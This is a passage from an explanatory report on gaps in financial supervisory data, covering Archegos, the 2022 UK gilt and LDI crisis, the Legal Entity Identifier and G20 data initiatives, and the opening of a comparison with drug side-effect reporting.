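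But investors can switch activities as well as legal forms. Archegos avoided the 5% disclosure rule by replacing shares with swaps that carried the same gains and losses. To stop this, a rule has to count economic exposure, whatever contract creates it. According to a source that ESMA cites, some European countries, including Germany and France, count total return swaps towards their disclosure thresholds, while Norway and Croatia do not. Even a well-drafted definition needs revising as banks invent new contracts.

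Transaction reports also leave out much of what determines whether a firm will fail. The EMIR data listed Archegos's swaps with European banks but not its cash, its total capital or its trades elsewhere. A report on the whole firm would include those, but it would be reliable only if the firm told the truth, which Archegos did not do when its banks asked. The best arrangement is probably for dealers to report every trade and for any firm whose combined positions pass a set size to report its whole balance sheet, whether it calls itself a hedge fund or a family office. For this to have worked with Archegos, American, British and European authorities would have had to pool their records, and someone would have had to act on the total before 22 March.

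## Why did the UK gilt crisis of 2022 surprise the authorities?

The Bank of England had written in 2018 about the danger of UK pension schemes using borrowed money to build up large holdings of government bonds, known as gilts. The schemes were not hiding anything, unlike Archegos, which lied to its banks about its positions. Yet when gilt prices plunged in September 2022, the Bank had to start buying gilts within five days to prevent a chain of fund failures. Much of what it knew about the funds that week came from conversations with their managers.

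### How liability-driven investment works

A defined benefit pension scheme promises its members a set income in retirement. The amount it needs today to keep that promise depends heavily on interest rates. Pinter (2023), in *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis*, gives the example of an inflation-adjusted payment of £100 due in 40 years. With expected inflation of 2% and an interest rate of 3%, the scheme needs about £67.60 now. If the interest rate falls to 2.5%, it needs £82.20, over a fifth more.

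Liability-driven investment (LDI) is a pension strategy that uses borrowing and derivatives so that a scheme's assets rise and fall in value with the pensions it has promised. Long-dated gilts suit this purpose because their prices, like the value of those promises, rise when interest rates fall. A scheme with enough money could buy gilts to match its promises, but many UK schemes did not have enough. Cunliffe (2022), then the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament in a letter of 5 October that more than 40% of them had been in deficit a year before the crisis. These schemes wanted to keep shares and other investments that might close the gap. So they put part of their money into LDI, which used repo loans or interest rate swaps to give them exposure to more gilts than they could afford to buy outright. By 2022 UK pension schemes had over £1 trillion in LDI strategies.

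Suppose an LDI fund has 100 of its investors' money, borrows 200 and holds 300 of gilts. A rise of one percentage point in yields cuts the price of a 20-year gilt by roughly 20%, with these results:

1. The gilts are now worth 240. The fund still owes 200, so it has only 40 of its own money left.
2. Its leverage has doubled, from three times its own money to six.
3. To get back to three times without new cash, it can hold only 120 of gilts. It must sell the other 120 and use the proceeds to repay debt.
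4. If its investors send 40 in cash instead, it can cut its debt to 160 and keep all its gilts, with 80 of its own money behind them.

The market therefore has to absorb 120 of sales if the investors cannot raise 40 in cash in time. By the same rough arithmetic, a rise in yields of about 1.7 points would wipe out the fund.

The pension scheme behind the fund may be better off after such a loss, because higher interest rates also reduce the present value of the pensions it owes. The Pensions Regulator, which oversees these schemes, estimated that their combined assets were 108% of what they needed in 2021 and 135% in September 2022. Most of the schemes that struggled to find cash that month were not short of assets.

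### From the mini-budget to the Bank's purchases

On 23 September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts in its "mini-budget". Investors sold gilts, and the yield on 30-year gilts rose by 1.6 percentage points in a few days. This timeline draws on the letter of 5 October and a second letter to Parliament, dated 18 October (Cunliffe, 2022).

| Date | Gilt yields | LDI funds and the Bank of England |
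|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Long-term yields rise by 0.3 points. | LDI managers voice their first concerns in calls with the Bank. |
| 26 September | The 30-year yield rises by about 0.5 points. | Managers warn of forced sales. Their figures imply at least £50 billion, in a market that usually trades £12 billion a day. |
| 27 September | The 30-year yield dips in the morning, then rises by 0.67 points by evening. | Managers say that several funds will probably owe more than they own and start winding up the next morning. |
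| 28 September | The 30-year yield falls by more than a point after the Bank's announcement. | The Bank offers to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts each weekday until 14 October. |
| 10 October | The 30-year yield on inflation-linked gilts rises by 0.63 points. | The Bank doubles its daily limit to £10 billion. |
| 11 October | Moves are smaller. | The Bank adds inflation-linked gilts to its purchases. |
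| 14 October | Yields fall, then rise again. | The Bank makes its last purchases. |

As gilt prices fell, LDI funds had to meet margin calls on both repo loans and swaps. Repo lenders had commonly accepted gilts without a haircut, but during the crisis some imposed haircuts of 2.5% to 8%, according to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *The use of LDI by pension funds* (2022), a transcript of evidence from two regulators. A fund that had borrowed the full value of £100 million of gilts might then need to find up to £8 million more.

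Some funds tried to sell gilts and found no buyers. If a fund had defaulted, the banks that had lent to it would have taken its gilts and probably sold them. Those sales would have pushed prices down further and caused more funds to default. Bank of England staff worked through the night of 27 September to design the Bank's gilt purchases.

The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts, £12.1 billion conventional and £7.2 billion linked to inflation, although its daily limits over the 13 days added up to £90 billion. It could buy so little partly because its promise to buy calmed the market. It also rejected offers at prices it considered too high. Bandera and Stevens (2024), in *Stable gilts and stable prices*, conclude that the purchases steadied the market without materially loosening monetary policy, which mattered because inflation was above 10%.

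Better data might have helped the Bank start buying inflation-linked gilts sooner. Pinter's study of individual trades shows that pension and LDI investors sold these gilts faster than ordinary ones from the first days of the crisis. The Bank heard about problems in that market around 28 September but did not start buying until 11 October. Cunliffe explains that it was unclear at first whether the funds would need to sell many of them. The Bank had also never bought inflation-linked gilts, and it would have had to change its systems to do so even if it had seen the trades earlier.

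### Who had which data

No authority oversaw the whole chain from the pension scheme to the bank that lent against its gilts.

| Authority | What it oversaw | What it had before the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | The banks that lent to LDI funds | Reports on repo loans and derivatives, and its own 2018 review |
| The Pensions Regulator | Pension schemes and their trustees | A 2019 survey of schemes, but no regular figures on LDI borrowing |
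| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | The UK firms that managed the funds' investments | Reports of bond trades, occasional reviews of LDI managers, and data on overseas funds with a lag of one month |
| Irish and Luxembourg regulators | Most of the funds themselves | The funds' regulatory filings |

The FCA's *Liability-driven investment funds* (2022), a letter to two Lords committees, describes a common arrangement in which a fund's legal manager in Ireland or Luxembourg is responsible for risk and delegates the daily investing to a firm in London. This division of labour made some sense, but it meant that the FCA supervised the people who bought the gilts while other countries supervised the fund that would fail. Data with a one-month lag was also no help, because the worst of the selling pressure built up in four days.

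The Bank had more relevant data than its reliance on phone calls suggests. Pinter combined records of gilt trades, repo loans and swaps. The swap records came from a trade repository like the one that held Archegos's trades. On 22 September, the day before the mini-budget, LDI managers, pension schemes and insurers together had net repo borrowing of about £135 billion, of which about £95 billion was secured against inflation-linked gilts. Between then and 14 October they sold more than £36 billion of gilts, and three firms accounted for over 70% of the group's sales to dealers.

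Firms that had borrowed more beforehand sold more during the crisis. In Pinter's most cautious estimate, a firm with 1% more repo borrowing against inflation-linked gilts on 22 September sold about 0.5% more gilts. So the reports contained useful information about where forced sales would come from.

That guide would have been harder to use before the crisis. Pinter published his study in March 2023, when he already knew which weeks to examine. A large asset manager can trade through dozens of legal entities, each with its own identifier, and he had to group them partly by checking codes and account names by hand. His figures show how much a firm had borrowed but not how quickly its clients could send it cash.

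### Why the cash came too slowly

About 85% of LDI money was in accounts that each belonged to one pension scheme. The rest was in pooled funds, which invest for many smaller schemes. The pooled funds caused the most concern. About a third of UK defined benefit schemes have fewer than 100 members, and their trustees might have to meet, take advice and sell other investments before they could send any money. Simon Walls of the FCA told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that LDI funds generally gave trustees a week to pay, and in extreme cases two. Some of the custodians that moved the assets were also struggling to process transactions by hand.

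Pinter points out that trustees of a pooled fund had a further reason to hesitate. A scheme that put in cash would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with the other schemes in the fund. If the rescue failed, the scheme would lose the new money as well.

Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *What caused the LDI crisis?*, argue that this slowness mattered more than the amount of borrowing. At the height of the crisis, the LDI funds' debt was at most 15% to 20% of the combined balance sheet of the funds and the pension schemes behind them. The schemes had plenty of good assets, but lenders to an LDI fund could claim only the assets held in that fund. UK life insurers, which make similar long-term promises but do not separate their assets in this way, came under less stress. By the end of October, pooled funds had sold about 11 percentage points more of their gilts than single-scheme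 accounts had.

Pinter and colleagues estimated how much the selling lowered prices by comparing gilts that LDI funds held in large amounts with gilts of similar maturity that they held in small amounts. The mini-budget should have affected both groups about equally, so LDI sales probably caused any extra fall in the heavily held gilts. This extra fall peaked at about 7%, roughly half the total fall in gilt prices. The estimate is probably low, because the method misses any effect that the sales had on all gilts alike, and because the Bank's purchases cut the selling short.

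The data also shows how an average could have misled a supervisor into thinking the funds were safe. At the start of September, LDI funds as a whole held assets worth less than twice their own money, but some had borrowed much more than the average and could not draw on spare money in the others.

### Were the data missing, or did officials underestimate a known risk?

There is good evidence that officials lacked data. Charles Counsell, then head of the Pensions Regulator, admitted to the Lords that his agency had not systematically collected figures on schemes' leverage or the buffers in their LDI arrangements. (A buffer is the rise in yields a fund can absorb before its own money runs out.) The regulator relied instead on conversations with schemes, on their trustees and on the 2019 survey.

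But the risk was already known. The FCA called it "well known" in its letter. The Pensions Regulator said it was "well understood" in the industry that higher yields would mean demands for cash, according to Professional Adviser's *Pensions regulator responds to MPs' LDI and gilt market queries*. The record mostly supports the regulators on this point, although they were under criticism and had an interest in showing that they had been paying attention. The retailer Next told the Bank in 2017 that higher interest rates might force LDI funds to sell assets, though it thought the risk relatively low.

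In 2018 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, tested whether the pension schemes that used derivatives most could meet margin calls if interest rates jumped by one percentage point. The test had two weaknesses besides the size of the shock. It looked at the biggest users of derivatives, but the most fragile part of the system turned out to be pooled funds for small schemes. It also covered margin calls on derivatives, while Pinter's results suggest that repo was a better guide to who had to sell.

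According to Walls, the choice of one point "came from the buffers that they were using at that time", where "they" are the LDI managers. If so, the exercise mainly tested whether the industry could survive a shock it had already prepared for. Testing a larger shock might have shown what would happen once those buffers ran out.

The Pensions Regulator also drew a reassuring conclusion from its survey, that schemes had spread their investments well and were watching their borrowing. But a member of the Lords committee pointed out that one table showed typical leverage of over four times on gilts bought with repo. Neil Bull, the regulator's investment specialist, replied that a leverage figure means little by itself, since a short-dated bond held with four times leverage can be less risky than a 30-year bond with two. He was right, but the limits of leverage figures were a reason to collect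 data on buffers.

The FCA came closest to spotting the problem in 2022. In March, as interest rates were rising, it questioned the largest LDI managers and found buffers of about 1.25 to 1.5 percentage points. It also asked how quickly they could get cash from pension schemes, which led some to shorten their deadlines. In May and June the funds met large margin calls without trouble. This was evidence that they could cope with a large rise in yields over several months, but it seems to have reassured officials more than it should have. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said that energy markets, cyber attacks and sanctions on Russia had been getting more of the regulators' attention. Sir Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, said in evidence published by UK Parliament that authorities in all the main financial centres had "essentially neglected" borrowing outside the banks.

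Officials tested for a one-point rise in long-term gilt yields, which was harsher than anything in the two decades before the crisis. Before the week of the crisis, the biggest one-day rise since 2000 had been 0.29 points. The four-day rise in September 2022 was more than twice the previous record, set in March 2020. Lord Agnew objected that everyone could see interest rates were going up, and Counsell replied that the problem was the speed. Counsell had the stronger argument about the forecast, because few people expected so large a move in less than a week.

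A supervisor can ask what would break the system without predicting that it will happen. Baroness Bowles asked why the regulators had not tested the funds to destruction, as banks do internally. Rathi accepted that nobody had run a reverse stress test, which starts from a failure and works back to the shock that would cause it. Even a crude version would have been worrying, because the pension and LDI sector owed about £135 billion in repo and the market in long-dated gilts traded about £12 billion a day, so the funds could not all sell at once.

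The authorities were therefore surprised more because they underestimated the risk than because they lacked data. The most important missing information was how long trustees needed to send cash, and the FCA had begun to collect it in March simply by asking, though only for a sample of funds.

It was also unclear which agency should have told pooled funds to borrow less, and complete data would not have settled this. The Bank did not regulate pension schemes, LDI managers or LDI funds. The FCA did not set borrowing limits for funds authorised abroad. Lord Eatwell pointed out that the Pensions Regulator's legal duties did not mention risks to the financial system. The regulator had also encouraged schemes to protect themselves against falling interest rates, and LDI was a main tool for doing so.

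### What has changed since

The first remedy was larger buffers. By mid-November 2022 the median buffer had risen to between 3.4 and 4 points, against a target of around 2.5. The Pensions Regulator backed calls from the Irish and Luxembourg regulators for buffers of about 3 points, according to Pensions Expert. In March 2023 the Financial Policy Committee recommended a minimum of about 2.5 points.

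A minimum buffer works much like a limit on borrowing. In the earlier example, a fund with 100 of its own money can survive a 2.5-point rise in yields only if it holds no more than 200 of gilts, or about 167 for a 3-point rise. Larger buffers require pension schemes to keep more money in or near their LDI funds and less in investments with higher expected returns. They also don't rule out forced sales. Cunliffe warned that funds would probably start selling before they had used up their buffers.

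Pinter and colleagues doubt that excessive borrowing was the core problem, so they would focus more on getting cash from pension schemes to LDI funds quickly. They accept that borrowing limits help in the meantime, because changing so many schemes' arrangements will take years. Some managers made emergency changes during the crisis to speed up payments, and the FCA said it wanted those changes to become permanent.

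Regulators also began to collect more data. The FCA asked LDI managers for figures several times a day at the height of the crisis and weekly afterwards. This was practical because about half a dozen managers ran most of the funds. Walls did not expect the weekly reports to continue indefinitely, since the FCA had tens of thousands of other funds to watch. The Pensions Regulator planned to start collecting a more detailed breakdown of schemes' assets in 2023, a project it had begun before the crisis.

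The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee wanted to go further. Its recommendations, listed in *Leveraged LDI strategies worsened September 2022 financial turmoil says Lords Committee* (2023), included much stricter limits and reporting on LDI borrowing. The Lords committee also proposed giving the Pensions Regulator a duty to consider the wider financial system, and letting the Financial Policy Committee direct regulators that failed to act on risks in the pensions sector. It asked the government to regulate the investment consultants who advise trustees, as the FCA had been urging since 2018.

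Between June 2023 and November 2024, the Bank of England ran a system-wide exercise to find out how about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, funds and clearing houses would act under stress. Each firm described how it would respond to a sudden market shock, and the Bank then asked how it would respond to the combined effect of all the firms' answers. The exercise suggested that larger LDI buffers had made the gilt market more resilient. It also found that banks would lend less through repo in a crisis than some funds expected. Ordinary filings could not have revealed this mismatch, because they record only the loans that banks have already made. The Bank's later exercise on private markets uses the same method.

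Gilt prices have fallen sharply again since 2022. In January 2025 the 30-year yield reached its highest level since 1998, and that April it jumped again during the turmoil over US tariffs. LDI funds came through both episodes without emergency purchases by the Bank. But the January rise took weeks, and neither episode came close to the 2022 rise of 1.6 percentage points in a few days, so neither tested the larger buffers against a shock as fast as the one that overwhelmed the old ones.

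## Can common identifiers and shared statistics close the gaps between countries?

No single country's authorities oversaw the whole chain in the gilt crisis, and this is common in international finance. Each country may have good records of its own banks and funds, but the records use different names and definitions, so nobody can add them up. Since 2008 governments have created a common code for companies, a common set of statistics and a confidential pool of data on the largest banks. All three have improved the data, but there is very little evidence that they have made anyone act sooner.

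### One borrower under three names

Suppose that banks in three countries have lent to the same group, an invented company called Northgate Metals.

| Lender | Borrower's name in the bank's records | Loan | Borrower's code | Parent's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British bank | Northgate Metals Ltd | $40 million | ending 17 | none |
| German bank | NORTHGATE METALS (UK) LIMITED | $35 million | ending 17 | none |
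| Japanese bank | Halden Finance BV | $50 million | ending 62 | ending 17 |

Without the last two columns, a supervisor who searches for "Northgate Metals Ltd" finds $40 million. A search for similar names finds $75 million, but it might also pick up an unrelated American firm called Northgate Metals Inc. Neither search finds the loan to Halden Finance, Northgate's Dutch subsidiary.

With a common code, the supervisor can be sure that the first two loans went to the same company. The parent's code then connects Halden to Northgate and brings the total to $125 million. (Whether Northgate would have to repay Halden's loan is a legal question that no code can answer.)

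### How the Legal Entity Identifier works

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is the 20-character code that Haldane was promoting in 2012, the year the G20 governments endorsed it. The first four characters identify the organisation that issued the code, and the next fourteen identify the company or other legal entity. The last two are check digits, calculated from the other characters to catch typing errors.

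A company gets its Legal Entity Identifier code from one of several dozen issuers, which include stock exchanges, business registries and private firms. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) set up in 2014, accredits the issuers and publishes every code and its record for free. A committee of more than 70 public authorities oversees the foundation. According to the FSB's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019), a company in almost any country could get a code for $65 or less and renew it for $50 or less.

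The company supplies its details, such as its name and address, and the issuer checks them against a business register or legal documents. Once a year the company is supposed to confirm that the details are still correct and pay the renewal fee. If it doesn't, the code lapses. A lapsed code still identifies the company, but the details may be out of date if the company has since moved, merged or changed hands.

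Since 2017 the record has also included the company's direct parent and the parent at the top of the group. This ownership data is the weakest part of the system. By June 2026, 89% of the entities with a code had reported that they had no direct parent, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026). The figure is so high partly because a parent counts only if it is an entity that includes the company in its own group accounts. A company owned by one person therefore has no parent, and ten companies controlled by the same person may appear in the data as ten unconnected codes.

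Another 4% of entities named a parent with a code, and 4% named a parent without one. So for about half of the companies that have a parent they can disclose, a supervisor can't use the codes to find that parent. Where both companies do have codes, issuers had fully confirmed only 51% of the links from public sources or documents, and for 43% they had relied on the company's word alone. In the Northgate example, a real supervisor would therefore be most likely to miss the $50 million loan to Halden when adding up the total.

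Even accurate identifier codes aren't enough to sort companies into useful groups. Pinter had to sort asset managers' entities partly by hand.

### Why companies get a code, and why they let it lapse

The number of active codes grew from 1.4 million in 2019 to 3.1 million in June 2026. But GLEIF includes lapsed codes in that total. Only 62% were in good standing, and almost 1.2 million had overdue records. LEI Worldwide, a firm that sells registrations, puts the number of lapsed codes in early 2022 at about 720,000, so it has grown by more than half in four years.

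Coverage depends mostly on whether the law requires a code. In 2019 the FSB found that in most of its member countries, reporting firms with codes accounted for close to 100% of the value of outstanding derivatives. Issuers with codes accounted for about 78% of the value of shares and bonds. But only 2% to 7% of eligible entities had a code even in Canada, the EU and the US, where use was most common.

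Derivatives dealers are large firms that might have adopted a common code anyway, so this comparison does not prove that mandates made the difference. India offers a better test. The authorities there have made a code a condition for credit, phasing in the rules by size of borrower. From 30 April 2024, borrowers with exposure of 100 million rupees or more needed a code before a lender could renew or increase their credit. In the quarter that included the deadline, the number of Indian codes grew by 12.1%, compared with 2.8% worldwide (GLEIF 2024). The Indian total grew by another 49.2% in 2025 (Kech 2026), and India now has more codes than any other country.

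Voluntary adoption is slow because the costs and benefits fall on different groups. A small manufacturer pays a fee every year for its code, but most of the benefit goes to regulators and large banks, which can use the code to add up the manufacturer's debts. The manufacturer may already have a cheap or free number from its national business register. Codes are also of little use to a bank until most of its customers have them, and in 2019 the FSB judged that coverage was still too low for voluntary use to spread by itself.

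Price does not seem to be the main obstacle. In 2019 Chinese companies could get and renew codes for free, but no rule required them to have one. In the second quarter of 2026 China's non-renewal rate was 97.8%, the highest of any country. Japan had no such rule in 2019 either, yet it now has the highest renewal rate, at 89.8%. But Japan has only about 13,000 codes, and their owners may be mostly financial firms that use them regularly.

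The FSB review counted 101 rules that mentioned the code, and about half of them required some or all of the firms concerned to get one. Only 12 member jurisdictions required renewal for any purpose. The parent companies of all the most important global banks had codes by then, but many of their subsidiaries did not, which would leave gaps in any attempt to trace a group like Lehman. The review recommended that governments consider requiring codes, with timely renewal, for every entity in major financial groups and for their counterparties, but the FSB's decisions do not bind its members.

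### The Data Gaps Initiative

A common code helps officials follow one company, but to see whether a country's banks are lending too much abroad, they need totals defined the same way in every country. The G20 Data Gaps Initiative, which began with the IMF and FSB's 2009 report on information gaps, has tried to produce these totals in three phases.

| Phase | Aim | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2015 | Agree on concepts and improve some existing collections | Build-up of financial risk, cross-border links, vulnerability to shocks |
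| 2015–2021 | Get every country to publish a minimum set of data regularly | Risks in banks and non-bank finance, derivatives, cross-border exposures, property prices |
| 2023–2027 | Fill newer gaps | Climate change, household income and wealth, financial technology, access to private and government data |

National statistics offices and central banks compile the figures. International bodies such as the IMF, the OECD and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, write the definitions and templates and publish much of the data. Participation is voluntary. The IMF and FSB have reported on progress to the G20's finance ministers every year, and the second phase added specific targets, in the hope that governments would not want to look worse than others.

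The peer pressure seems to have worked reasonably well. In their 2022 closing report on the second phase, the IMF and FSB said that quarterly data covered the foreign assets and debts of almost all the participating economies. Most of these economies also had accounts showing how a shock might pass between sectors, for example from companies to banks. But the unfinished work included data on banks' international lending, companies' cross-border exposures and repo, which had all mattered in 2008.

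Some of that work was unfinished in 2025. China's data on its banks' worldwide lending fell short of the required quality, and South Africa had made no progress on its own, according to the country notes in the IMF's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative* (2025). A country can also publish on schedule and still get the figures badly wrong, as the US did with Treasuries held in the Cayman Islands.

The initiative began because officials couldn't trace financial exposures in the financial crisis, but much of its third phase is about other things. Seven of the phase's 14 recommendations concern climate change, and none is about hedge fund borrowing or repo. These priorities reflect what G20 governments wanted in 2022, and carbon accounts are worth having.

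The IMF measures progress mainly by asking the governments. For each of 12 recommendations, the 25 participants say whether they have closed the gap, are working on it, do not consider it material or have other priorities. (Where a government did not reply in 2025, the IMF used an assessment by the experts leading the work.) That makes 300 answers, and in August 2025 they looked like this:

- 38 gaps closed, of which 14 were in energy accounts
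- 187 gaps being addressed
- 5 gaps not material
- 70 gaps that were not an immediate priority.

A gap counts as closed when the data is on an official government website. This is a sensible test for a statistics programme, but it doesn't measure whether anyone uses the data. The second category is also generous, as it includes governments that only plan to start a programme. Some of the data is also slow by design. The deadline for publishing household income data is 18 months, and South Korea and the EU lost their "closed" rating because they missed it.

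Governments told the IMF that their biggest difficulty was getting the underlying records from companies, regulators and other parts of government. In some countries, the statistics office was still waiting to sign an agreement with another public body. Agencies in different countries also struggle to share data, which is unsurprising given these domestic difficulties.

### Data on named firms

Published statistics add companies together, so they don't show what officials wanted to know about Lehman. The loans to Northgate and Halden would appear only as part of the totals for lending to British and Dutch companies. To find out which banks would lose money if a particular firm failed, supervisors need data that names individual firms.

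Hsu (2023), in *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference*, described an early attempt to compile it. Hsu was then acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks, but he had worked in the 2000s at the SEC, where examiners became curious about a popular trade. A bank would buy a top-rated security yielding, say, 0.25%, pay 0.15% a year to insure it against default, and keep 0.10%, apparently without risk. The trade barely appeared in reports to senior managers because the insurance seemed to cancel the risk.

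The same few specialist insurers, such as Ambac and MBIA, sold most of this protection. An analyst at the New York Fed had also noticed the trade and phoned Hsu to suggest comparing notes. Together the two agencies drew up a table of how much protection each bank had bought from each insurer. Hsu called the totals "eye-opening". A bank could not have known from its own records how much the insurers had promised everyone else. He does not say that any bank cut its exposure as a result.

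Supervisors from several countries used the table as a template in late 2008. They began collecting each large bank's 20 biggest exposures to other banks, to non-bank financial firms and to other companies, according to *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects*. In March 2013 the work moved permanently to the BIS's International Data Hub, which expanded the lists to the top 50. By October 2023 the hub was receiving data on 30 banks from 11 jurisdictions, some of it monthly.

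Access is restricted. The hub sends its reports to designated staff at the supervisors in the banks' home countries. According to the BIS, international institutions can receive special reports only if all of those supervisors agree and the figures are combined to hide individual banks. A country where these banks do a lot of business but none has its headquarters would not normally see the reports on named firms.

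There are good reasons for this caution. As with Form PF, a leak could start a run, here on a bank that had lent heavily to a failing firm. Banks also hand over the data under national confidentiality laws, and a supervisor who passes it abroad depends on foreign officials to protect it. Supervisors might well refuse to contribute if they could not control who saw the result. The drawback is that the people who watch the whole system, at the IMF and the FSB, generally work from totals.

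The second phase of the Data Gaps Initiative included a recommendation on data sharing, and central banks formed a network called INEXDA to exchange experience in handling detailed data. Italy reported in 2025 that members had been working on a common catalogue and on methods for protecting confidentiality. These are useful steps, but being able to find a dataset in a catalogue doesn't give a foreign supervisor the right to open it.

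The hub's lists can also miss a fund with enormous total debt if it borrows from all 30 banks but ranks just outside the top 50 at each.

### Non-bank finance

The hub collects its data from banks, so hedge funds and other non-bank firms appear in it only as the banks' counterparties. The FSB has tried to fill part of this gap with an annual monitoring exercise, in which participating economies report on the size of their non-bank sectors and those sectors' links with each other and with banks. The exercise can pick up new kinds of lender. Argentina's central bank, for example, supplies figures on online non-bank lenders.

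Annual totals can show that lending has moved from banks to funds over several years, but they are of little use for following a leveraged trade. The swap-spread trade fell and recovered during 2025, and figures for two successive year-ends might have shown almost nothing of this.

The second phase therefore also asked countries for monthly data on securities financing, which covers repo and the lending of shares and bonds. By 2022, only some had started to report it. According to the IMF's 2025 report, France was still working on arrangements to exchange its data. South Africa had done better on the broader task and had greatly expanded its measurement of non-bank finance at the request of the central bank's financial stability staff.

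The third phase covers some newer forms of non-bank finance. In July 2025 the participants began a trial collection of data on crypto assets, including stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. By August none of the 25 economies had closed the gap in crypto data, although 17 were working on it. Two had closed the gap in data on lending by financial technology firms. Neither collection would have helped much with the crises of 2020 to 2022, when the trouble came from hedge funds, a family office and pension funds.

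### Has any of this led to faster decisions?

The best claim for shared statistics comes from the euro crisis. In 2011 investors feared that Greece would default, and the worry spread to Portugal, Ireland, Italy, Spain and their banks. According to Hsu, the supervisors' report on shared exposures was "highly valuable" because nothing else gave authorities the whole picture. This is plausible because the report was designed for this kind of problem. But he was speaking at the hub's anniversary celebration, and he did not name a decision that the report changed or brought forward. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

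The IMF and FSB similarly say that published statistics helped governments respond to COVID-19. They were assessing their own programme, and the pandemic also disrupted data collection. Better figures on household and company debt may have helped governments design support over the following months. But in the days when the Treasury market was breaking down, the Federal Reserve relied on market prices and calls to dealers.

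Most of the evidence on the LEI is about convenience. The FSB reported that many authorities had seen better data and analysis, and that the code helped them track market abuse across firms and countries. Only the US and EU members, which had the most rules using the code, reported cost savings. It is hard to find a documented case of a supervisor tracing a failing firm's exposures sooner because of it.

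Common identifiers ought to help with applying sanctions. A bank that has to freeze a company's assets needs to know whether a customer with a similar name is the same company or a subsidiary, and a code could settle that in seconds. Yet there seems to be no well-documented example of a government or bank using the codes to apply sanctions faster. The data is also poor in some of the places where it would matter most. In the second quarter of 2026, companies did not renew 71% of the codes due for renewal in Russia, 80% in Belize and 69% in the Seychelles. Sanctions may explain some of the Russian lapses, because they make it harder for companies to pay an issuer. Companies that want to hide their owners also have little reason to keep their records up to date.

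Hsu thought that the hub's reports mattered less than the contact between officials who had to work out what to ask and how to answer. His story about the insurers supports this view. The two agencies had no common code or international database at the time, and they found the concentration because an analyst at one phoned the other.

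## How quickly do reports of drug side effects lead to action?

Action on reports of drug side effects is often slow. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found a median gap of six years between the first report of a side effect and the drug's first withdrawal in any country. But in April 2021, US officials paused use of a COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after authorising it, because of six cases of a suspected side effect. Researchers can measure these delays because drug regulators collect reports of harm that has already happened and publish dated warnings and withdrawals. In finance, outsiders can rarely tell whether a confidential filing led to a decision.

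### How a report reaches the regulator

Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and thousands of babies were born with severe limb defects as a result. Doctors in several countries saw the same unusual defects, but nobody was collecting the cases in one place, and the German manufacturer kept selling the drug until November 1961. The Netherlands, Britain and Denmark were the first to set up reporting systems in the 1960s, and the World Health Organization started an international monitoring programme, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. The United States had never approved thalidomide, but the scandal helped pass a 1962 law that, among other things, required companies to report side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

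These systems rely on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients or companies send in without a systematic search for cases. In the US, a report about a drug usually travels like this:

1. A patient falls ill and tells a doctor. Either of them can report it to the FDA through its MedWatch programme or tell the manufacturer, but the law does not oblige them to do so.
2. If the manufacturer hears of a serious side effect that is not on the drug's label, it must tell the FDA within 15 calendar days. It sends in less urgent cases periodically, every quarter for the first three years after approval and then once a year.
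3. FDA staff search the database for patterns and read individual cases.
4. If they suspect a problem, they may check it against other data. The FDA can then change the label, warn the public, restrict the drug's use or, rarely, take it off the market, as *Five years of safety profile of bevacizumab* explains.

The 15-day deadline runs from when the company hears about the case, which may be months after the patient fell ill. The cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, for example, went on sale in August 2003, and a statistical signal for a known side effect, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, appeared in the FDA's data in early 2004. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* estimates that the signal would have appeared four to seven months earlier if every report had arrived within 15 days of the reaction.

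### What a cluster of reports means

The FDA processes more than two million drug reports a year, according to Practical Neurology's *FDA Updates Adverse Drug Events Reporting Schedule*, so its staff need a way to sort them. A common tool is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular side effect with the share for all other drugs. Here is an invented example:

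| | Reports of liver injury | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

The ratio is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. Analysts often look more closely at a ratio of 2 or more based on at least three reports, so this one would stand out.

A ratio of 10 does not mean that drug A makes liver injury ten times as likely, because the calculation leaves out how many people took the drug. The ratio is the same whether the 20 reports came from 2 million users (one per 100,000) or from 2,000 (one per 100).

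The ratio also depends on what else people report. If 200 more patients report nausea, liver injury falls to 20 reports out of 400 and the ratio halves to 5, although the drug is no safer for the liver. Publicity can raise the ratio. If instead a newspaper story about drug A prompts doctors to report 30 liver injuries they would otherwise have ignored, the drug has 50 liver reports out of 230 and the ratio rises to about 22. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, a 2026 editorial, points out that such figures reflect the reporting process as much as the drug.

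Even a report of a genuine illness does not prove that the drug caused it. For example, doctors may prescribe drug A mainly to people who already have liver disease. The FDA warns users of its public database that "there is no certainty that a suspected drug caused the event", according to BioSpace's *FDA To Publish Drug-Related Adverse Event Reports Daily*. A high ratio is a reason to read the 20 cases carefully and then look for better evidence.

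### How much goes unreported

The best-known estimate of under-reporting comes from a 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir. They gathered 37 studies that compared the number of side effects doctors had reported with the number found by closer monitoring in hospitals and general practices. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported.

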